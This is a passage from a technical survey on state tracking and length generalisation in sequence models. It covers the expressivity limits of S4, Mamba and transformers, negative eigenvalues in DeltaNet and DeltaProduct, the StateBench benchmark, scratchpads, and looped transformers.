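Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers and about log T bits of precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that also limits transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, neither model can track permutations of five objects at every length. The models' designers had suggested that, because the models carry a state, they could track state as RNNs do. An earlier proof that linear models can simulate any RNN assumed an unlimited number of layers.

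The argument depends on the product of the matrices for all the symbols in a string. In S4 this product is a power of one matrix, and in Mamba it is a separate product of ordinary numbers for each entry in the memory. TC⁰ circuits can compute both. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, TC⁰ circuits can't compute the product of a long series of arbitrary matrices, where the order matters.

Merrill and colleagues built a version of S4 that can use any matrix for each input symbol. One layer can run any finite automaton by multiplying its memory by the matrices that represent the automaton's transition functions.

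They also proved that following a chess game is as hard as tracking five objects if each move is written only as its start and end squares. The proof uses a fixed series of twelve moves that swaps two black pieces, so a sequence of swaps can be written as a sequence of chess moves.

In the experiments, networks tracked three groups with 60 elements each, which kept the multiplication table the same size. The groups were a counter modulo 60, A5, and the even permutations of four objects combined with a counter modulo 5. For each string length, the researchers recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 per cent accuracy. An RNN and the modified S4 needed one layer throughout. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the strings of A5 got longer, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers for the combined group, although fixed-depth circuits can solve it.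 S4 and Mamba usually needed no more layers than the transformers. The networks were trained and tested at the same lengths, so the experiment shows how much depth a length requires but not whether a network extends its solution to longer strings.

### Negative eigenvalues

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix scales vectors in some direction. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the numbers on the diagonal. Most linear recurrent networks keep them between 0 and 1, which prevents the memory from growing without limit.

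Yash Sarrof, Yana Veitsman and Michael Hahn proved in 2024 that networks with diagonal matrices of this kind can't solve parity at every length if they round their numbers to a fixed precision. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to non-diagonal matrices, showing that a linear recurrent network with a fixed number of layers can solve parity only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

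The proof uses a string of 1s. After k symbols, the memory depends on powers of one matrix. If all the matrix's eigenvalues are zero or positive, every entry in these powers eventually grows, decays or settles, so the rounded memory stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, and its memory stops changing too. Parity changes with each added 1, so the network fails on long enough strings.

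Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, as does any cycle whose length is not a power of two. A rotation by 120 degrees has such eigenvalues, and a network that applies it at each 1 returns a vector to its starting direction after three 1s. Layers with only real eigenvalues, such as those with real diagonal matrices, can't do this. On a string of 1s, one such layer can alternate between two values, a second can use that alternation to produce a cycle of four, and a third can produce a cycle of eight.

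DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network whose matrices are not diagonal. At each symbol it computes a unit vector k and a number β, and multiplies the memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. If β is 0, the memory doesn't change. If β is 1, the network erases the part of the memory that lies along k. If β is 2, it reverses that part, reflecting the memory. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can't perform reflections.

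Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of β to 2, and similarly let Mamba's factors range from −1 to 1. Neither change adds any computation. They trained the networks on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The modular arithmetic task includes multiplication, as in 2 + 1 − 2 × 2 − 3, and the answer is the remainder after division by 5.

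| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic | The same with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, factors 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, factors −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Negative eigenvalues raised Mamba and DeltaNet from chance to perfect accuracy on parity. Mamba still did poorly on modular arithmetic, as expected, because its matrices can't rotate. DeltaNet makes only one reflection per symbol, but two reflections make a rotation. In an expression such as 3 + 2 + 4, each new number comes with an operator, so DeltaNet can spread one rotation over the two symbols.

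The low scores are less informative than the high ones, because a different training set-up might raise some of them. The researchers also trained the sLSTM, a recent nonlinear variant of the LSTM, and got 0.787 on modular arithmetic, although its developers had reported a perfect score.

### Permutations as products of reflections

Swapping two objects is a reflection. If the memory is (x, y, z) and k is (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), a reflection with β = 2 gives (y, x, z). One layer of DeltaNet can therefore track five objects if every symbol swaps two of them, and strings of swaps can produce all 120 orders.

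Grazzi and colleagues tested this with strings of 32 symbols. A one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully and generalised to longer strings, while a five-layer DeltaNet without them failed soon after length 32. On the standard permutation task, where one symbol can move all five objects, every network failed on whole strings before length 30. When the researchers spread each rearrangement over four symbols, a five-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues did well up to about 200 symbols, or 50 rearrangements.

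Each reflection changes only one direction, so some rearrangements need several. Suppose the memory has five numbers, one for each place, and a symbol moves every object one place round a ring. This move leaves the memory unchanged only when all five numbers are equal, so it changes four directions and needs at least four reflections. Four are enough, because each swap is a reflection and four swaps produce the move.

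*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) lets the network make several reflections at each symbol, with computation that grows in proportion to their number. Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer with r reflections per symbol can track any reversible automaton in which no symbol moves more than r + 1 states. With more layers, such networks can recognise every regular language, although the number of layers in the construction may grow exponentially with the number of states.

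Siems and colleagues trained one-layer networks on strings of up to 128 permutations and tested them on strings of up to 512. The networks needed two reflections per symbol to track three objects reliably beyond the training range, and four to track five objects, as the theorem predicts. Two reflections were enough for S4 and A5, although the theorem's general construction uses three for S4 and four for A5.

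The explanation is that the 24 rotations of a cube put its four long diagonals in all 24 possible orders. Tracking the order of four objects is therefore the same as tracking the orientation of a cube. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. A5 corresponds in the same way to the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron, which rearrange five cubes inscribed in it.

To check whether training had found this solution, the researchers recorded β for all 24 permutations in a network trained on four objects. The network had twelve heads, which are separate memories that work in parallel. In one head, both values of β were close to 2 for every permutation, and three dimensions accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the directions k. This fits the cube solution well, but the match is approximate and doesn't prove that the network is correct at every length.

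Adding layers worked less well than adding reflections. With one reflection per symbol, even five-layer networks did not learn S4, the group of permutations of four objects. Learning the permutations of three objects took three layers, although Siems and colleagues prove that two can be enough. Networks limited to non-negative eigenvalues failed even at the training lengths, however many factors they used.

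More reflections did not improve scores on tasks that don't need them. On the parity test that Grazzi and colleagues had used, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues now scored 0.982, and versions with two, three and four reflections scored 0.896, 0.932 and 0.982. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet had the best score of the four, 0.915. Computing parity exactly needs only one memory value and a factor of −1, so the lower scores come from training rather than from a limit on what the network can represent.

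### A correction for rounded arithmetic

Grazzi and colleagues proved that parity needs a negative or complex eigenvalue under the simplifying assumption that the network multiplies its matrices exactly and rounds only the results. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* showed that the conclusion can fail if the network rounds at every step.

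The counterexample is a DeltaNet update with k = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1. It multiplies the memory by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Suppose the network rounds every product to two decimal places and the memory is (0.12, 0.15).

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Memory before | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| After one symbol | 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |
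| After two symbols | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |

The memory alternates between two values forever, so the network can output whether the number of symbols is even. With exact arithmetic, the memory would instead reach (0.1152, 0.1536) after the first update and stay there.

This cycle depends on the order of the arithmetic, and the proof assumes that the network applies its operations from left to right. If the network added the two products first and rounded only the sum, (0.12, 0.15) would never change. The cycle also disappears if a computer combines the updates before applying them, which is what makes linear networks fast. The square of this matrix, rounded in the same way, is the matrix itself, so any number of combined updates has the same effect as a single update.

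Another construction needs no rounding and updates a two-number memory in two steps for each symbol. The first step adds the second number to the first, and the second step subtracts the new first number from the second. Each step's only eigenvalue is 1, but repeating the pair takes (1, 0) to (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (1, 0). This cycle of six states is enough to track parity. However, DeltaNet can't perform either step, and Grazzi and colleagues proved that a product of its matrices with β between 0 and 1 can rotate the memory only while shrinking it.

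The November paper also shows that Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an added gate that can shrink the whole memory, can implement a flip-flop. One layer can erase a stored value and write a new one with β = 1, and ignore a blank with β = 0. Stacks of these layers can recognise every language in the overwrite class without negative eigenvalues. Nobody yet knows exactly which cyclic tasks the version with non-negative eigenvalues can track.

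### StateBench

StateBench, the benchmark in the same paper, tests all four memory classes on strings far longer than those in training. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables and then a long list of updates, and the network has to output the final values.

The benchmark first generates a problem from the hardest class, in which some updates swap two variables and others set a variable to a new constant, and then derives three easier versions from it. The counting version replaces each copy from another variable with an addition to the variable's own value, modulo a fixed number. The overwrite version replaces each copy with the value it would have produced. In the write-once version, every update repeats the variable's starting value. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so differences in accuracy are more likely to come from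 the type of memory required.

One study trained transformers, Gated DeltaNets and hybrids that combine the two kinds of layer. Each network had 275 million parameters and started from random weights. The training problems had 8 to 256 updates, and the test problems had up to 64,000, or 250 times as many as the longest training problem. The transformers used either rotary position encodings or none, and the other networks had eigenvalues either from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

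On the write-once, overwrite and counting versions, Gated DeltaNet was perfect at every length tested, and the hybrids were nearly perfect. Transformers did not generalise reliably to longer problems on any of the three. On the write-once and overwrite versions, transformers without positional encodings got worse beyond 256 updates, while those with rotary encodings stayed accurate up to about ten times that length. The write-once failure can't come from a lack of expressive power, because every update in that version repeats the right answer and a transformer needs to find only one mention of the variable.

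Swaps were harder for every network. Transformers did not fully learn them even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned them in training. With non-negative eigenvalues it failed soon after 256 updates, while with negative eigenvalues it kept working up to roughly ten times the training length. Hybrids followed the same pattern. In theory, a Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track any finite automaton at every length, so training found a solution that only approximates the rule.

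The researchers did not expect networks with non-negative eigenvalues to succeed on the counting problems, and this success led them to the result on rounding. That result shows that suitable weights exist for a cycle of two, but not that the trained networks rely on rounding. Larger cycles may need a different explanation.

The researchers also measured each problem's sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a value could change the final answer. The median was 8 per cent for the write-once and overwrite versions, 76 per cent for counting and 75 per cent for swaps. Among the swap problems, networks did worse on the more sensitive ones. Hahn and Rofin had studied this difficulty in transformers, and the result extends it to recurrent networks. Training first on the least sensitive problems made almost no difference, except for a slight gain at the training lengths for transformers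 with rotary encodings.

### Combining symbols in a tree

A network without a linear update can also process a string in parallel by learning to combine neighbouring pieces. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) train a single small network that takes two vectors and returns one. It combines symbols 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then combines the results in the same way until one vector is left. A final layer turns that vector into an answer.

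The tree resembles the pairing that some transformers learn, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers with different weights in each. The log-depth unit uses the same weights in every round and adds rounds as the string grows. A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds and one of 500 takes nine, so the longest test strings need three more rounds than the longest training strings, while an RNN would need 460 more steps.

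This gives the same answer as reading from left to right only if the grouping does not matter. The designers encourage this by starting the unit close to simple addition, with learned gates that control how much of each input it lets through. If a round has an odd number of pieces, the last one passes through unchanged.

Pert and colleagues trained networks on 21 regular languages, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Six of the languages were new "prefix languages", in which only the first few symbols determine the answer. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds for some of the tasks.

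| Task | RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer with ALiBi | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 100 |
| Even pairs | 77.4 | 100 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 100 |
| Recall the first of two possible symbols | 82.2 | 100 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 92.7 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 96.0 |

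The log-depth unit scored 100 on 18 of the 21 tasks. It scored 98.5, 98.1 and 96.0 on the other three, which were brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 deep. A transformer with randomised rotary positions scored 98.7 on the deepest brackets but only 49.9 on parity.

The bracket errors probably come from gaps in the training data. The unit needs a training example of at least 24 symbols to learn to join a piece that leaves twelve brackets open to one that closes all twelve, and examples with exactly that structure are rare among random strings of up to 40 symbols. When Pert and colleagues trained on longer strings, accuracy on all three tasks rose to at least 99.9 per cent.

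Gated DeltaNet scored 53.4 on parity but got perfect scores on StateBench's counting problems. The two experiments are hard to compare because Pert and colleagues used much smaller networks and trained them on only one answer per string. The range of the eigenvalues may also matter, since the original DeltaNet allows only non-negative ones.

The log-depth unit was less successful outside the regular languages. On ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on lists of digits, every network lost accuracy beyond the training range of 5 to 40 symbols. The unit scored 67.8 per cent on problems of about 60 to 80 symbols with no deeper nesting than in training, and 41.5 per cent on problems of 101 to 200 symbols with deeper nesting and longer lists. Two other tree-shaped networks did better on the shorter problems, scoring 72.5 and 79.2 per cent. Penalising the unit during training when its answer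 depended on the grouping improved its ListOps results.

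## Written-out steps, repeated layers and large language models

The log-depth unit adds rounds as strings get longer, but an ordinary transformer applies the same number of layers to a string of 40 symbols as to one of 4,000. It can do more work on a long string by writing intermediate steps on a scratchpad, because it runs again for every symbol it writes. It can also apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer strings. With either method the network only has to learn one short step, but repeating that step usually stops working at some length beyond the training range.

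### Parity on a scratchpad

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, used a simple scratchpad for parity. The network reads the whole string and then writes the running state after each symbol, 0 for even and 1 for odd. For 11011011 it writes 10010010, and the last digit is the answer. Each new digit depends on the previous digit and one symbol of the string:

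| Digit just written | Next symbol of the string | New digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the parity automaton's transition table. A network that has learned its four cases does not need to count the 1s, and each step depends on only two inputs however long the string is.

The network also has to find the right symbol at each step. If a separator stands between the string and the scratchpad, that symbol is always n places back, where n is the string's length. Training on strings of up to 20 symbols therefore covers distances only up to 20, while a string of 40 symbols requires a distance of 40 at every step. The network can't search for the symbol by its content, because the string is full of identical 0s and 1s. So a scratchpad can replace a count not seen in training with a distance not seen in training. Liu and colleagues avoided this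 in their 2022 experiment by writing each state directly after its symbol and biasing attention towards nearby positions.

### Fine-tuned language models in 2022

Anil and colleagues took four LaMDA models, which are Google language models already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on parity without a scratchpad. The models had from 244 million to 64 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Fine-tuning used strings of 10 to 21 symbols, and the test covered lengths 3 to 40. All four models did poorly outside the training range, and size made little difference.

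In another experiment, every string had 30 symbols and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range but, on average, no better than guessing outside it. They gave one fixed answer when a string had many more 1s than 0s and another when it had many more 0s, so their accuracy swung between 0 and nearly 100 per cent from one count to the next. The capped counter makes the same kind of error.

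Fine-tuning with a scratchpad did not solve the problem. To test whether unfamiliar distances were the cause, Anil and colleagues added dummy symbols on both sides of the string and the scratchpad, which kept the distance between each written digit and its symbol the same at every length. This helped, but the models still did much worse on long strings. They made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they performed correctly on short strings, so errors building up over many steps can't explain these mistakes. Anil and colleagues concluded that attention was not finding the relevant part of the input because the other symbols act as distractors.

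Worked examples in the prompt did better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story, with numbered steps, about a coin that a series of named people flip or leave alone. After being shown a few short solutions, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters solved problems of up to 20 flips far better than chance. The numbers and names probably helped, because the model can match a written step that mentions "Williams" to the one sentence about Williams.

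After fine-tuning on prompts that contained worked examples, this model's error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. Even a constant error rate limits the length the model can handle reliably. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, the whole scratchpad is correct 82 per cent of the time at 20 steps, 37 per cent at 100 steps and about once in 23,000 attempts at 1,000 steps. The benefit of examples also depended on what the model could already do. It was initially weak at a second task, tracking the values of variables through a short Python program, and fine-tuning with examples in the prompt generalised to longer programs no better than fine-tuning without them.

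### An automaton inside the network, and a failed length test

Zhang, Du and colleagues (*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, 2025) looked for the transition table inside a transformer that writes its states. Chain-of-thought is another name for a scratchpad. They trained networks similar to GPT-2 to write the state after every symbol, using the three groups of 60 elements from Merrill and colleagues' experiments, including A5. These transformers learned strings with up to 100 times as many symbols as they had layers, whereas transformers without written states failed on long strings of A5 even when trained on strings of that length.

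At each step the network combines one of 60 previous states with one of 60 symbols, which gives 3,600 pairs. Sixty of these pairs lead to any given state. Zhang and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the units in the last layer each become active mainly on the 60 pairs that lead to one particular state. They also found that two strings activated almost exactly the same units if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different units if they did not. An automaton requires both properties, and recurrent networks acquire them when their hidden states merge.

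The network also used its scratchpad as an automaton would. When the researchers put errors into earlier written states, its next state was still almost always right. When they changed the most recent state, accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent, because the network carried on from the wrong state. Training on strings with such errors raised that accuracy to 89.6 per cent.

For the length test, Zhang and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 symbols and left out the positional encoding because they expected this to help. The table gives the percentage of strings on which every state was right.

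| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer with written states | 99 | 98.3 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 24 | 8.8 | 0 |

Ten extra symbols reduced the transformer's accuracy to zero. The units that store the transition table do not depend on length, so the failure more likely comes from the attention that fetches the next symbol, though Zhang and colleagues did not determine the cause. Changes to the training data had made the network cope with skipped steps and scratchpad errors, but they found no change that fixed the length failure, and suggest that this may need a different architecture or training method.

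Later models have failed in the same way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to write out the order of five objects after every swap. It solved every problem at the training lengths, up to 32 swaps, but only 0.8 per cent of problems with 256 swaps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a language model generalises better to longer inputs on parity and variable tracking if it updates an internal state instead of writing its steps into the text. One likely reason is that written steps make the text longer, so attention has more positions to search.

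### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more sequential steps on longer strings without needing more weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind for parity. An answer cell to the right of the string starts at 0. In each round the whole string moves one place to the right, and the cell flips if the symbol that reaches it is a 1. The table shows this for 1101.

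| Round | Symbol that reaches the answer cell | Answer cell |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The final 1 means "odd". Each round uses only neighbouring positions, so the network never has to look up a symbol at an unfamiliar distance. A RASP-L program can carry out one round, although nobody has found a program that does the whole task.

Fan and colleagues trained their networks on only the final answer, without these intermediate steps, and ran the block once for each symbol in the string. Training the same weights to be right after nine rounds on a nine-symbol string and after ten rounds on a ten-symbol string favours a step that works in every round. They also added the original string back into the network's vectors at the start of each round, which generally improved the results.

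The looped network, trained on parity strings of up to 20 symbols, was almost perfect on strings of more than 40. It did better than an ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the block, and a network that repeated a shared block exactly 20 times for every string. As the capped counter showed, a test at about twice the training length is fairly weak.

The network also has to stop at the right time. In the main tests, Fan and colleagues told it how many rounds to run. They also tried stopping at the round where the network was most confident. This worked well on tasks such as addition and copying, where the answer stopped changing after enough rounds. On parity the answer kept changing, and choosing a stopping point separately for each string was less reliable.

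In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, looped transformers handled longer strings than ordinary transformers did, but still failed to learn the longest ones.

### When looping helps, and where it stops

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used a version of the permutation task in which five people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs. They trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps, using only the final answer as the training signal, and ran the looped networks for as many rounds as there were swaps. The table shows the percentage of problems in which all five balls were right, averaged over three seeds.

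| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One looped layer, no positional encoding | 90.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| One looped layer, sine and cosine encoding | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with each swap spelled out as a sentence | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four wider looped layers, no positional encoding | 99.4 | 35.1 | 0.2 |
| Twelve ordinary layers, no looping | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 or less |

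A single symbol stood for each swap, except where the table mentions sentences. All the networks in the table were perfect or very nearly perfect on 2 to 10 swaps, so the differences appear only on longer problems.

Looping worked much better when one symbol stood for a whole swap, presumably because the network did not have to work out from several words who swapped with whom. It also worked better with a larger looped block and without ordinary positional encodings, which tie each swap to a place in the string. Ordinary transformers solved no problems of 20 to 40 swaps, even when they were made larger.

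A positional signal that repeats every two swaps may also help. With six looped layers, it raised the average on 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3 to 27.3 per cent. But the three networks without any positional signal scored 29.4, 17.8 and 10.8 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance.

Extra rounds helped a little on 20 to 40 swaps. One network scored 20.0 per cent with one round per swap and 29.4 per cent with a quarter more rounds, but only 24.4 per cent with three times as many. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gradually refines its answer rather than performing exactly one swap per round. On 40 to 80 swaps, no setting made any real difference, and the networks got about one ball in five right, as they would by guessing.

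*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines why looped networks break down. In its main task, a network starts from one item and follows a chain of instructions, each leading from the current item to another, so it has to track a state as an automaton does. The networks trained on chains of up to 11 instructions. One type, which followed Fan and colleagues' design, kept the current item at the position where it gives its answer. In each round it attended to the next instruction and updated the item.

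Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored item with one from another problem, at steps beyond the training range. The network applied its own next instruction to the new item, so it was reusing the same step at lengths absent from its training.

The stored information deteriorated in much longer chains. With 30 input symbols, the network got right only 5.5 per cent of the steps just beyond the training range. When the researchers replaced the vector that stored the current item with the one from the same problem cut to 20 symbols, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6 per cent. The instructions were the same in both cases, so the stored vector caused much of the error.

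A signal in the network's vectors that marks which instructions it has not yet used also weakened further along the chain. The network is unlikely to recover from a mistake because it overwrites its only copy of the current item in every round. This is similar to numerical drift in a recurrent network whose units are not saturated.

Wang and colleagues address this deterioration. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, and looped the middle eight. After each round, they rescaled every position's vector to its size after the first round, so that the vectors could not grow or shrink over hundreds of rounds. They also trained the network to give the state after one swap in round 1, after two swaps in round 2 and so on. After training on up to 32 swaps, the network got all five objects right on 99.5 per cent of problems with 256 swaps and 95.5 per cent of those with 512. These scores are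 averages over six seeds, which differed considerably at 512 swaps.

Both changes mattered. In a related test, networks were trained on up to 16 moves. Those without the rescaling worked only up to about twice that length, while those with both changes were still accurate at 256 moves, the longest length tested.

The network's answer was correct for only a few rounds, so Wang and colleagues also trained it to output a signal showing whether it had finished. With this signal, it scored almost as well at 512 swaps as it did when they set the number of rounds themselves.

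Correct intermediate states are often unavailable outside artificial tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that the first ten moves of a long problem form a short problem, so the network's own answer to the short problem can serve as the target for round 10 of the long one. A network trained this way, with only final answers from the data, scored 85 per cent at 16 times its training length.

Larger models did not make the method more reliable. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best of three seeds was perfect at 16 times the training length, but the averages were 71.7, 57.8 and 80.7 per cent because some seeds led to solutions that did not work on longer inputs.

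### StateBench on large language models

The networks in these looping experiments were trained on the task they were tested on. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also reports how language models perform on StateBench, its test of tracking variables through long lists of updates, without being trained on it.

The study tested Olmo 3, an openly available transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid of the same size that combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. It also tested smaller models with 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. These models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The researchers presented every problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes and people moving between rooms, and reported each model's result in its best format.

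Almost all the models did well when every update repeated a variable's starting value. When updates overwrote the old value, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 per cent accuracy, and accuracy fell as the problems got longer. On problems with swaps, every model scored at chance at every length. Small hybrids had learned to track swaps when trained on them, but the larger hybrid evidently did not learn to do so from ordinary text.

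The format of the problems made a large difference. In the easiest format, "magic numbers" are hidden in ordinary prose, in the style of RULER, an existing test of models on long texts. On write-once problems, the small models were nearly perfect in this format but close to chance when the same updates were written as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells. The larger models also did better on long problems in the RULER style. The performance of Jung and colleagues' looped networks also depended on wording, even though they were trained on the task itself.

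The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final values themselves. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On counting and swap problems, their accuracy fell as the problems got longer, reaching chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The longest problems in the benchmark have about 15 tokens per update, so this range is very roughly 700 to 4,000 updates.

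These models therefore solve short versions of the hard tasks but fail on long ones. This does not show which method they use, because either a small error rate per step or a shortcut that works only on short problems would produce the same decline in accuracy.

Counting and swaps may also matter for ordinary programming. The researchers took code samples from the existing CruxEval benchmark and measured how often changing a value mid-run could change a program's result. Many of the programs were about as sensitive as StateBench's counting and swap problems.

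### Whether pretraining removes the limits

Large models might escape the limits of small ones because they have learned from so much text. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this on tasks whose difficulty C-RASP predicts. In one pair of tasks, the network sees a string and then a query symbol, and has to report what came after that symbol in the string. For the string a3b5a7 and the query a, the answer is 3 if the task asks about the first a and 7 if it asks about the last. The first-occurrence task has a C-RASP program that uses positions, but the last-occurrence task is equivalent to the flip-flop and has no such program.

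The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. They shifted the position numbers at random during training, as Liu and colleagues had done. The model made no errors on the six tasks that have a program, but it made errors on all four that do not. Copying appeared in both groups, because it has a program if every symbol in the string is different but not if symbols repeat.

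Pretraining did change which tasks were easy. Without fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters copied strings of up to 50 repeating symbols almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program exists for this task. They were poor at finding what followed the first occurrence of a symbol, although a C-RASP program exists for that. They were also better at reporting the symbol after the query than the one before it. The theory does not predict this difference, and fine-tuning mostly removed it.

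The predicted weakness in copying reappeared on longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin. Copying errors almost always began after a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph, with different tokens following it. To continue correctly, the model has to identify which occurrence it has reached.

This is good evidence that pretraining does not remove the limits, at least for models of this size. But the fine-tuning experiments used only one model, and Llama and Qwen use rotary encodings, which the formal guarantee does not cover. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that a language model could call an ordinary program to do the copying when complete reliability is needed.

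### Length tests with unknown training data

A test of length generalisation requires knowing which string lengths the model saw in training. The experimenters who trained a small network on strings of up to 40 symbols know that a string of 500 is new to it. Outside researchers usually can't say this about a commercial language model, whose training text may include long lists of coin flips, step-by-step records of program runs, or exercises from a textbook on automata. A correct answer on a string of 500 symbols could then be an in-distribution result.

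Knowing the maximum length of a model's training texts helps only a little in establishing its training range for state tracking. The Olmo models trained first on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and then on texts of up to 64,000, so the StateBench researchers could mark which problems were longer than any training text. But an 8,000-token document might contain a chain of hundreds of updates or none, so the training range for state tracking could be much shorter than the longest text. It could also differ between formats, since program code contains many more variable updates than stories about painted cubes.

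Failures are harder to interpret too. Because the 7-billion-parameter models scored at chance on swaps even on short problems, their failure on long ones is not a failure of length generalisation. The commercial models' decline is closer to one, but nobody outside the companies knows how long the longest problems in their training data were.

Fine-tuning restores some control because the experimenters choose the lengths of the fine-tuning strings. The GPT-2 model may have seen longer examples of the same tasks during pretraining. These could only have made the test easier, so its errors on strings of 101 to 200 symbols are still evidence that it did not learn a rule that works at every length. Its perfect scores at those lengths are weaker evidence that it learned such a rule.

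## What a passed length test shows

A network may score highly on longer strings without having learned the automaton's rule, even when experimenters know exactly which string lengths it was trained on. A program that ignores its input would pass the standard length test on some regular languages.

### Languages that get easier with length

The language of binary strings that contain 11 has an automaton with three states. One state is for strings that contain 11, and the other two are for strings that don't, split by whether they end in 1. The first state is absorbing, meaning the automaton never leaves it. Nearly all long random strings reach this state, so a program that always answers "yes" gets more accurate as random strings get longer.

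| Length | Random strings without 11 | Accuracy of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 in 1,024 | 85.9% |
| 20 | about 1 in 59 | 98.3% |
| 40 | about 1 in 4,100 | 99.98% |
| 100 | about 1 in 1.4 billion | almost 100% |

The capped counter's accuracy on parity falls to 50 per cent on long strings, which exposes the error. Here, longer strings hide it.

The flip-flop has no absorbing state, but every write erases whatever came before it. If "write 1", "write 2" and "ignore" are equally likely, only one random string in 59,049 has no write among its last ten symbols, whether the string has 40 symbols or 40,000. A network that reads only the last ten symbols would pass a length test on such strings, which is why Liu and colleagues made up to 98 per cent of the instructions "ignore" in their flip-flop tests. In parity and the permutation task, no symbol erases what came before it,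 because no symbol takes two different states to the same state.

Randomly generated automata are often forgetful. In *MLRegTest* (2024), van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues generated automata with up to 20 states and up to 10 symbols, including each possible transition with probability one half. On average, 88 per cent of the resulting languages were strictly local, meaning that a list of forbidden short substrings defines each one. The strings without 11 are an example. A network can recognise such a language by checking a few neighbouring symbols at a time, however long the string is. Automata with fewer transitions were much less likely to have strictly local languages.

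### Balanced samples and near misses

Researchers usually guard against a network that always gives the same answer by testing it on equal numbers of strings inside and outside the language, so that such a network scores 50 per cent. Strings of the rarer kind can be hard to find. Drawing random binary strings until one has no 11 takes about 4,100 attempts on average at length 40 and 1.4 billion at length 100. Van der Poel and colleagues instead count the paths through the automaton and use the counts to make every string of a given length equally likely.

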